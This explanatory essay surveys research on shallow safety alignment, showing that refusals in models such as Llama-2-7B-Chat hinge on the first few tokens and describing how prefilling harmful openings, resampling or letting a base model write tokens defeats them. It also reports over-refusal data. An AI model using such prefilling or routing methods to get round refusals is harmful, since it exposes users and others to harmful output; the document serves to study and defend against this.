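# Shallow Safety Alignment and What Happens to Refusals When a Base Model Writes Part of the Response

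## Base models, aligned models and the wish to combine them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, then train it to answer requests helpfully and to decline those that would cause harm. This second round of training makes the answers better but also more alike. Some researchers now try to recover the lost variety by letting the earlier version of the model, from before the second round, write part of each response. In many models, the safety training seems to act mostly on the first few words of a response, a pattern called shallow safety alignment. If the earlier version writes some of those words, the combined system may be less likely to refuse harmful requests.

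### Writing one token at a time

A model writes in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and on everything written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the response y, the probability of the whole response is a product with one factor per token:

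P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A response of three tokens whose probabilities, each at its own turn, are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.36.

Each factor depends on the text already in place, regardless of where that text came from. A person can fix the first tokens in advance, which is known as prefilling, or a second model can supply them. The first model then computes the rest as if it had drawn those tokens itself. Two models can therefore share a single response, switching from one to the other between tokens, and neither needs retraining.

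Because the model samples each token, the same request can produce a different response each time. The responses vary more when the model spreads probability more evenly across the possible tokens.

### Two models and two senses of alignment

A base model has learned only to predict text. An aligned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Researchers often use Meta's Llama 3 models to compare the two, partly because Meta published both versions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the two stages of training. In the first, the largest model learned to predict the next token over 15.6 trillion tokens of text. In the second, it trained for several rounds on example answers and ranked pairs of answers. Apart from some filtering of the first-stage text, the safety work took place in the second stage.

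The word "alignment" covers both learning to follow instructions and learning to decline harmful requests. Definitions often combine the two. For example, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as fine-tuning towards "human intent, ethical principles, and desired behavioral norms".

Developers can train a model to follow instructions without training it to be harmless, so a model can be well aligned in the first sense and hardly at all in the second. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained some models on human ratings of helpfulness alone, and others on separate ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Their earlier experiments had shown that training on human ratings made models much better at following instructions, and that models trained on both sets of ratings were significantly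 more harmless than those trained on helpfulness alone.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also interfere with each other. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues recall that many of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. They blamed too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports the same tension in reward models, the programs that score responses during training, when they learn both aims jointly. The two aims are not simply opposed, though, since in the same experiments reward models trained for harmlessness did better than those trained for helpfulness at marking down answers that look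 helpful but mislead.

Several studies of combined models measure only response quality, which limits what we can conclude from them about safety. A high quality score indicates that a response is fluent and does what the user asked, but complying with a harmful request is a safety failure.

### Counting refusals

A refusal is a response that declines the request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" in the opening, which is the first few tokens of the response. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the harmfulness rate is the share that receive a response a judge considers harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use the harmfulness rate in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the responses, so one response changes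 the rate by 0.3 percentage points.

These two rates need not add up to 100 per cent. A response can be harmless without being a refusal, because it is vague, wanders off the subject, or gives only the safe part of the help. OpenAI now trains its models to give that kind of partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes a method that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards help that stays within safe limits. It reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than the earlier model o3, and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. Counting only refusals would class many of GPT-5's partial answers as failures.

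In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models, asked them 1,840 safety questions, and used two automatic judges to rate the responses, one for compliance and one for harm. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. In the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, the two often moved in opposite directions as training continued. The results also depended on which questions were asked. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, an eight-billion-parameter Llama looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

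Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and these models tended to answer safety questions with a single letter too. The harm judge labelled many of these incoherent answers unsafe. The measured harmfulness rate of one four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent after the fine-tuning. The researchers attribute such jumps to a loss of capability that the judge misclassified as a loss of safety. Base models also produce a good deal of incoherent text, so it seems likely that the same error could affect tests of any system that lets a base model write.

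A model can also have a low harmfulness rate because it refuses too much. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a best friend. The Llama team track it because a model that always refuses is "maximally safe, but not helpful in the slightest". When they placed a separate filter on the requests to and responses from their largest model, violations of their safety policy in English fell by 86 per cent and false refusals roughly doubled. Anyone who claims to have protected refusals therefore has to report both the harmfulness rate and the over-refusal rate.

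### Measuring how far two models differ

Refusal and harmfulness rates describe whole responses. To find the tokens at which two models part company, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the next token it is

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum, over all tokens v, of P(v) × ln[P(v) / Q(v)]

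Suppose the vocabulary held only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Given a harmful request, an aligned model might assign them 0.9 and 0.1, and its base model 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146

At a later position, the aligned model might assign the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the base model assigns 0.5 to each. The same sum is then 0.020, less than a fiftieth of the value in the opening example. If the two models agreed exactly, every logarithm would be zero and so would the divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting the base model first in the opening example gives 1.363 instead of 1.146.

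Qi and colleagues compute this quantity at each token position. They take a harmful request with a response already written out, give both models the same text up to a given token, and compare their probability distributions for the next token. This shows how much training changed the model's output at each point in the response. It doesn't show which model is safer, so a claim about refusals also needs refusal rates.

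### What the base model still has

The aligned model is safer and better at following instructions, but people may still want the base model because its answers vary more when a user repeats a request. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the user asks for a summer destination in the United States. A base model names different places on different attempts, while the aligned model often names the same one.

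The researchers measured the effect on Llama-3-8B, a base model with eight billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its aligned counterpart. They took requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept those that had no single right answer. Each model wrote ten responses per request.

| Model | Distinct groups among ten responses | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
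| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model is about three times as varied, and the aligned model scores about six times as high on quality.

Both columns follow the procedure in *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which counts two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names therefore does not count as different. A classifier decides this by comparing each new response with one member of every existing group, and it starts a new group if none match. It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs. For quality, a reward model scores each response, and the scores are converted to a scale from 1 to 10.

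On that scale 1.28 is close to the minimum, so the 8.13 should be read with caution. A rambling or broken response adds to a count of groups as much as an original one does, provided it differs from the others. Wang and colleagues print the two models' answers to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The base model's story ends after Mary and Spot go to the park and play with a ball. The aligned model's story is three times as long and follows a shy girl and her golden retriever through the woods to a hidden clearing full of wildflowers. Few readers would prefer the base model's story. People want the base model's range of possibilities, preferably without its prose.

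Other models show the same narrowing. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten responses to each of 200 questions and grouped them by shared pairs of words. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 groups per question and the aligned version 3.58. All ten responses fell into a single group on 28.5 per cent of the questions for the aligned model, against 1 per cent for the base model. This grouping method is cruder than the classifier, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for Llama. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 aligned models from 2024 and early 2025 and found similarly little variety across companies. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct responses in ten, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04. Within a family, the larger models were often more repetitive.

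One simple remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often, but this lowers quality. The alternative is base-model drafting, meaning any decoding method in which a base model proposes or writes some of the response's tokens. In *Nudging* (2024), Fei, Razeghi and Singh tried to improve a base model's answers by having a small aligned model write tokens wherever the base model was uncertain. Wang and colleagues seek more varied responses with a router, a rule that decides at each step whether the base model or the aligned model writes the next token. They evaluate their method on 11 measures of diversity and two of quality, none of which counts refusals. Their impact statement acknowledges that greater diversity "might amplify harmful generations if safeguards are not in place" and recommends the usual content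 filters.

How serious that worry is depends partly on which stage of training removes the variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that responses were already strikingly similar after instruction tuning, the first of three alignment stages, and the similarity may go back to the base model. This suggests that much of the variety is lost when a model learns to follow instructions, and that a method that reversed only that part of training would leave refusals intact. The published models don't allow that separation. The Llama team trained on helpfulness and safety examples together, so a token chosen by the base model lacks the effects of both. If refusals depend mainly on the opening of a response, letting a base model write part of the opening may remove them.

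## Which tokens alignment training changes

When a base model writes part of a response, it can change the outcome only where it chooses a different token than the aligned model would. In 2023, researchers developed a simple way to locate these positions and found few of them. Nudging and some other methods for combining two models build on that finding. However, the researchers studied models that are now old, and newer kinds of training change different numbers of tokens, sometimes in different places.

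### Looking up each token in the base model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an aligned model write a response, taking its most probable token at every step. For each token in the response, they then gave the base model the request and everything the aligned model had written before that token, and checked where the token ranked by probability in the base model's whole vocabulary. They did this for 1,000 requests, with Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, as the base model and its chat version as the aligned model.

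| Category | Rank of the aligned model's token in the base model | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | First | 77.7% |
| Marginal | Second or third | 14.5% |
| Shifted | Fourth or beyond | 7.8% |

The base model's first choice therefore matched the aligned model's token at more than three-quarters of positions. For three pairs of models of this size, Lin and colleagues reported that 5 to 7 per cent of positions were shifted, slightly less than the table implies. One of the three aligned models was trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings, and the other two were trained only on example responses.

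The words that carried information were mostly unshifted. In a response that gave the Chihuahua as its answer, the breed's name, weight and length were also the base model's first choices. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Here" and the first part of "Remember" in closing advice. Words that introduce a refusal or a warning also shifted often, including "cannot", "sorry", "However" and the first part of "apologize".

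The shifts were also more common early in a response. Averaged over the 1,000 requests, the KL divergence between the two models fell as the response went on, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose, nearly reaching 1 at some positions. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's token ranked higher than fifth, on average, in the base model's predictions.

These shares were measured with the base model reading text that the aligned model wrote. Agreement at the fiftieth token therefore means only that the base model would continue the aligned model's response in the same way, though it might never have reached that point by itself. For example, once a response has begun with "I cannot", a base model may well agree on most of the words that follow, and the method would count those words as unshifted. The 1,000 requests also mixed ordinary instructions with safety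 questions, so the averages do not describe harmful requests alone.

A token's rank can also stay the same when its probability changes a lot. Suppose the aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.95, while the base model gives it 0.4 and every other token less. The position counts as unshifted because the token ranks first in both models, but the base model would pick a different token 60 per cent of the time if it sampled.

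### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their result as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had turned a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Without changing any weights, Lin and colleagues placed a set of instructions and three example exchanges ahead of each request, and by their own evaluation strong base models then matched or surpassed their aligned versions.

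Such evaluations may reward style too much. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but accuracy on mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising. They also trained Llama-3-8B separately on two sets of 1,000 examples. It solved 14.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after training on the general examples of Zhou and colleagues, and 46.5 per cent after training on mathematics examples. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the responses of the model trained on general examples in 84.4 per cent of cases and those of the model trained on mathematics in 0.24 per cent. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

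Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute comes from vague terms. They propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to model θ

On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. The researchers found a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, that raised the base model Olmo3-32B's score on school mathematics to 72.2 per cent. Without such a program, the base models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. The shortest possible program is uncomputable, so the program lengths they report are upper limits.

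Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how high a score one has in mind. A little added information can be enough for a good score, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues show, but the best score may require much more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) instead distinguishes training that makes existing behaviour more likely from training that extends what a model can do. Supervised and reinforcement training can each do either.

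In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested responses to harmful questions, which neither Raghavendra and colleagues nor Vergara-Browne and colleagues had done. They adjusted only Llama-2-7B's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible next token, and trained this adjustment to imitate the chat version. The harm score comes from a set of harmful questions, and lower scores are better.

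| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harm score | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.84 | 3.7% |
| Base model with adjusted final layer | 1.00 | 14.0% |
| Base model trained on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples | 4.63 | 5.8% |
| Chat version | 1.00 | 23.0% |

The adjusted final layer reproduced the whole measured gain in safety but only about half the gain in mathematics. The safety gain can't have come from refusing everything, since the mathematics score also rose. The two models differed most in the first ten or so tokens, where the adjustment brought the divergence close to zero, but it worked less well later in the response.

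Training on the 1,000 general examples made the model answer like an assistant, but also made its responses to harmful questions more harmful than the base model's.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the test because they see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to knowledge that a change to the final layer can bring out. Their objection matters less for refusals because, whether or not the change is called superficial, a simple adjustment at the last step was enough to make Llama-2 safe on these questions. This suggests that the base model's internal state already distinguished these questions from ordinary requests.

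The superficial alignment hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from, while shallow safety alignment is about which parts of a response safety training affects. Evidence for one is at most indirect evidence for the other, because a model could learn to refuse from very few examples and still refuse reliably at any point in a response, or it could need extensive training and refuse only at the start.

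### Where the base model is uncertain

Lin and colleagues' method needs the aligned model's response before it can find the shifted positions, but a router has to decide while the response is being written. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh found a signal that requires only the base model, which is the probability of its most likely token. When that probability is low, no single token dominates the base model's prediction.

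They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B on 200 questions from each of three collections. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's token ranked below third in the base model, the same test as Lin and colleagues' shifted category. Their main figures are for Llama-2-70B on school mathematics. Where the base model's top probability was below 0.1, its top token differed from the aligned model's more than 90 per cent of the time. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at over 80 per cent of the alignment-related positions, but at only 11 per cent of all positions.

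Most positions where the base model is uncertain need not be alignment-related, though. If alignment-related positions make up 5 to 7 per cent of the total, as in the smaller models that Lin and colleagues tested, four-fifths of them would account for roughly 4 to 6 of those 11 percentage points. At the remaining uncertain positions, the aligned model's token is still among the base model's three most likely tokens.

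The threshold can also miss up to a fifth of the alignment-related positions, where the base model is confident but the aligned model writes something else. Refusals might be among them, since a base model could be quite sure how to begin answering a harmful request. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, and results from school mathematics cannot show whether the threshold misses refusals.

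The base model can add the most variety at positions where many different tokens are plausible. Alignment training disproportionately changed the model's predictions at these positions, so using the base model's token there may add variety but also undo some of the training.

### What training for reasoning changes

Since Lin and colleagues' experiments, developers have added a lot of training on mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers a program can check. Some of it is supervised, meaning the model learns to imitate example responses. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the successful ones more likely.

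*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied Lin and colleagues' categories to supervised training and to a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Supervised training left 78.9 per cent of token positions unshifted, 15.6 per cent marginal and 5.5 per cent shifted, much like the older chat models. GRPO left 95.1 per cent unshifted, 4.8 per cent marginal and only 0.2 per cent shifted. The words that shifted under supervised training included many from the exercises' wording, such as "requested" and "allowed". Under GRPO, they were more often words used in calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

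These figures describe one extra round of training. The researchers use "base model" to mean whatever model they started from, and one of their three starting models had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's responses. The shares therefore don't measure how much a finished assistant differs from a model trained only to predict text.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team did start from such a model, Qwen2.5-32B, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They measured the changes with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that gives the same value whichever model comes first. More than 98 per cent of positions showed almost no divergence after training with SimpleRL, a reinforcement learning method, and more than 83 per cent after DAPO, a less constrained one. Supervised training of the same model changed far more positions. The average divergence was higher near the start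 of the response with all three training methods, and it rose slightly again near the end with the two reinforcement methods.

*SRFT* (2025) reports the same contrast between supervised and reinforcement training for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports it for a larger one, on questions both with and without reasoning. However, reinforcement learning does not always keep changes small. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), a model trained with GRPO stayed close to the base model at most positions on 30 hard mathematics problems, while one trained with another reinforcement method, RLRT, diverged sharply at far more positions.

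With newer training, the base model's uncertainty is also a weaker guide to which tokens change. SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain, but DAPO changed many where it had been confident. A router that relies only on uncertainty would miss those positions.

It is also less certain that the changes are concentrated early in the response. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They measured how often 1.5-billion-parameter models would have chosen a different token at the same position. Disagreement with a base model or an ordinary instruction-following model fell to about 20 per cent early in the response, then rose back to about 30 per cent and stayed there. Disagreement between an instruction-following model and its base model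 fell and stayed low.

The difference in size could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, because a third small model, which had also learned to reason, agreed closely with the large one from the beginning. Much of the disagreement came at the start of sentences, in words such as "Wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". It fell from about 40 to 15 per cent within a sentence's first few tokens and rose again at the start of the next. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

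*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) supports a version of the hypothesis. In its experiments on a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, a small amount of supervised training was enough to teach the form of a response, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. These results suggest that "superficial" describes supervised training better than reinforcement learning. All these studies of reasoning used problems with definite answers, so they don't show whether refusals in a reasoning model also depend on later sentences.

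### Why a few tokens can change the whole response

Changing a small share of tokens can change behaviour a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than supervised training and usually improved the models more. The average mathematics score of their four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 64.2 to 69.0 with GRPO and to 65.0 with supervised training.

The Qwen Pilot Team tested the effect by mixing tokens from two models in one response. In one experiment, the base model wrote the response, but the reinforcement-trained model chose the token wherever the two diverged strongly. In another, the team reversed the roles. They scored both mixtures on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

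| Reinforcement method | Main writer | Tokens from the other model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Below 8.5% |

Substituting about 29 tokens from the base model erased SimpleRL's entire accuracy gain. The first few substitutions lowered accuracy noticeably, and further ones lowered it more. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable in context, so a reader would not easily have spotted the damage. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which replacing a small number of the base model's tokens recovered the trained model's accuracy.

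Both experiments chose their positions deliberately, and most tokens matter much less. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) tests which tokens matter in a response from GPT-3.5. At each position, the researchers tried every alternative token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5 per cent, had the model finish the response 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers. They call a token a forking token if replacing it leads to a very different outcome.

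In one response, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia", the first name of another actress. After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer. The researchers found at least one abrupt change of this kind in 43 per cent of responses on a general knowledge test, 27 per cent on school mathematics, 7 per cent on story writing and none on a simple coin-flipping task. They analysed about 30 responses per task, so these percentages are rough.

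A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such points are sparse. It used hundreds of continuations per position instead of 30, this time with two eight-billion-parameter models. Most of the fluctuation from token to token disappeared, which means it had come from the small samples. The outcome stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at a few points.

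The 2024 paper warns that a single token might also tip a model into harmful language, but neither study tested refusals. Some simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. Take the harmful request from the earlier example of KL divergence, where the aligned model begins a refusal with a probability of 0.9 and the base model with a probability of 0.2. Suppose that the aligned model, once a refusal has begun, completes it 99 per cent of the time, and that after any other first token it returns to a refusal 5 per cent of the time. The probability of a refusal is then

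aligned model writes every token: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.896

base model writes only the first token: 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.238

In a 200-token response, the base model would write one token, or 0.5 per cent of the text, and this would remove almost three-quarters of the refusals. The result depends heavily on how often the aligned model recovers, meaning that it returns to a refusal after a different start. If it recovered 50 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, the refusal rate would be 0.598.

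## Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that when Llama-2-7B-Chat's response began with a few tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful output in roughly half of cases. They attribute this to shallow safety alignment, meaning that training had taught the model little more than how to begin a refusal. They released their paper in June 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Other researchers have since found the same weakness in newer models and proposed explanations that only partly agree.

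### Starting a refusal for the base model

Qi and colleagues studied the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, using the 330 harmful instructions and the GPT-4 judge described earlier. The aligned models' refusals nearly always began with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent.

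The researchers then gave openings of this kind to the base models and let them write the rest.

| Opening given to the base model | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness rate, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

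With no opening supplied, the aligned Llama had a harmfulness rate of zero and the aligned Gemma a rate of 2.1 per cent. A few opening words therefore closed most of the gap between the base and aligned models without changing the base models' weights. Qi and colleagues find this unsurprising. In ordinary writing, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and a base model learns that pattern. But this also means that safety training can make a model look safe just by making refusal openings more likely.

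Whether a base model continues a refusal partly depends on the exact words that begin it. An apology can come before help as well as before a refusal. Adding "but I cannot" to "I apologize" cut the base Llama's rate of harmful responses from 14.4 to 2.1 per cent. After "I cannot" alone, the same model gave a harmful response about one time in six. A base model that takes over after only two or three tokens of a refusal may therefore not finish it.

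Some of the harmless responses may not be refusals, because base models often write incoherently. Even with no opening supplied, 31.4 per cent of the base Llama's responses were harmless, partly because base models sometimes refuse on their own. The experiment shows that the opening strongly affects whether harmful content follows, but it does not show how well a base model refuses.

### Comparing the models on a harmful answer

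Lin and colleagues compared the models on text that the aligned model had written, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. To see what happens when the response doesn't start with a refusal, Qi and colleagues computed the KL divergence on harmful answers to all 330 instructions. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused had written these answers.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. At the start, the aligned model gives most of its probability to a refusal. After it has read several tokens of an answer, its next-token predictions are much closer to the base model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a similar decline in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 in the first tokens to about 0.5 within the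 first 20.

A low divergence later in the response does not mean that the aligned model never recovers. Suppose that, at each later position, the aligned model turns back to a refusal with a probability of 0.01 and the base model with a probability of 0.0001, and that they agree on everything else. The divergence at each position is then

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999) = 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036

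This is about a thirtieth of the 1.146 in the earlier example of an opening. But over the next 50 tokens, the aligned model has a 39.5 per cent chance of switching to a refusal at some point (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and the base model has a 0.5 per cent chance. Small per-token differences can add up over a long response, so researchers have to measure recovery directly.

### Starting an answer for the aligned model

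Qi and colleagues measured how much refusals depend on the first few tokens by reversing their first experiment. They started Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of harmful answers and let the model continue.

| Tokens fixed in advance | Share of responses with harmful output |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Without fixed tokens, the share of responses judged harmful was close to zero. Five tokens produced almost three-quarters of the effect of 40, and going from 20 to 40 made hardly any difference. But even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43 per cent of the responses were judged harmless. This model's safety training therefore has some effect beyond the opening, though a much weaker one.

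A response can also miss its usual refusal by chance. When Qi and colleagues varied only the sampling settings, without prefilling, they obtained harmful output for 54.9 per cent of the instructions. They explain this the same way they explain the effect of prefilling. If safety depends on a few tokens, a random draw that avoids those tokens can be enough to prevent the refusal.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Ordinary training raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6 per cent. For Gemma, the rate was 81.6 per cent without the penalties and 1.9 per cent with them. This is good evidence that the first few tokens determine whether a model refuses,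 because the later tokens were fairly free to change and the models still usually refused.

### How a safe total can hide an unsafe continuation

Qi and colleagues use an extreme case to show how a model can pass a safety test with most of a harmful answer intact. Write h₁ for the first token of the answer and x for the request. The probability of the whole answer is

P(whole answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of the answer | x, h₁)

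Suppose training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this answer by itself, and a test that samples complete responses never finds it. But if something else supplies h₁, only the second factor matters, and the model always completes the answer.

The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. In the following invented example, two kinds of training make a harmful answer equally unlikely.

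| Model | First token | Rest, given the first token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| After shallow training | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| After deeper training | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Working alone, the two trained models each give the harmful answer once in 200 attempts. If a base model writes the first token of that answer, the shallowly trained model completes it half the time and the more deeply trained model one time in 20. An aligned model's harmfulness rate when working alone therefore cannot predict how safe it will be when another model writes part of the response.

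### What the training examples leave out

Qi and colleagues explain shallow alignment by pointing out that nothing in the usual training process specifies how far into a response safety should reach. People write the examples for supervised training, and a person who wants to show a refusal starts refusing at the beginning of the response. Writing half of a harmful answer first would be very odd, so the model sees no examples of a response that starts out harmful and then changes to a refusal.

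Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. As the model learns to open with a refusal, fewer of its responses to harmful requests begin any other way, so it has fewer chances to learn to recover after starting a harmful answer. If 99.9 per cent of these responses open with a refusal, the model could be penalised for continuing a harmful answer in only about ten of every 10,000.

Training on ranked pairs of responses may also put more weight on the opening of a response. *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate study by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (led by a different Qi), found that the difference between preferred and rejected responses often lies in the early tokens. The study looked at human preferences in general, so its result supports the explanation but does not test it on refusals.

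### When the opening already decides the outcome

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the argument about rewards into a mathematical one. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Young assumes that training minimises

λ × (expected harm) + D(P ‖ P_base)

Harm is a score between 0 and 1 for the complete response, and λ sets its weight. The second term is the KL divergence from the base model, which keeps training from damaging the model's other abilities.

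Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Each new token moves this expectation up, down or not at all. Young calls the average squared size of the move the harm information at that position:

I_t = the average of (h_t − h_{t−1})²

Added up over all positions, the harm information equals the total variance of harm. The earlier example of a single request shows how unevenly it can be spread. The aligned model there began a refusal with a probability of 0.9. The response ended without a refusal 1 per cent of the time after that token and 95 per cent of the time after any other. If every response without a refusal counts as harmful, the expected harm before the first token is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.104. The harm information of the first token is

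I₁ = 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.104)² + 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.104)² = 0.080

The total variance is 0.104 × 0.896 = 0.093. The first token accounts for about 85 per cent of it, and the later tokens account for the rest.

Young proves that the harm score's contribution to the training signal at a position is at most a constant times the square root of I_t. If the first k tokens settle the outcome, I_t is zero at every later position, so the harm score adds nothing to the training signal there. The second term still penalises every departure from the base model, so the best solution is to change only the opening. On this view, developers should expect shallow alignment from the goal they set, and more data or longer training with the same goal would not make it deeper.

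The average in I_t covers the responses that the model itself writes, so a harmful beginning that the model almost never produces adds almost nothing to it, even if the later tokens would decide the outcome in that case. Qi and colleagues make the same point about rewards.

Two conditions of the proof do not quite hold in practice. The training signal for later tokens vanishes entirely only if the opening fully determines whether the response is harmful, but Llama-2-7B-Chat avoided harmful output in 43 per cent of cases even after 40 fixed tokens. Young's calculation of where training ends up also assumes that training can adjust each position separately. The same weights produce every token, so training that changes the opening can affect later tokens too.

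### Text that continues as it began

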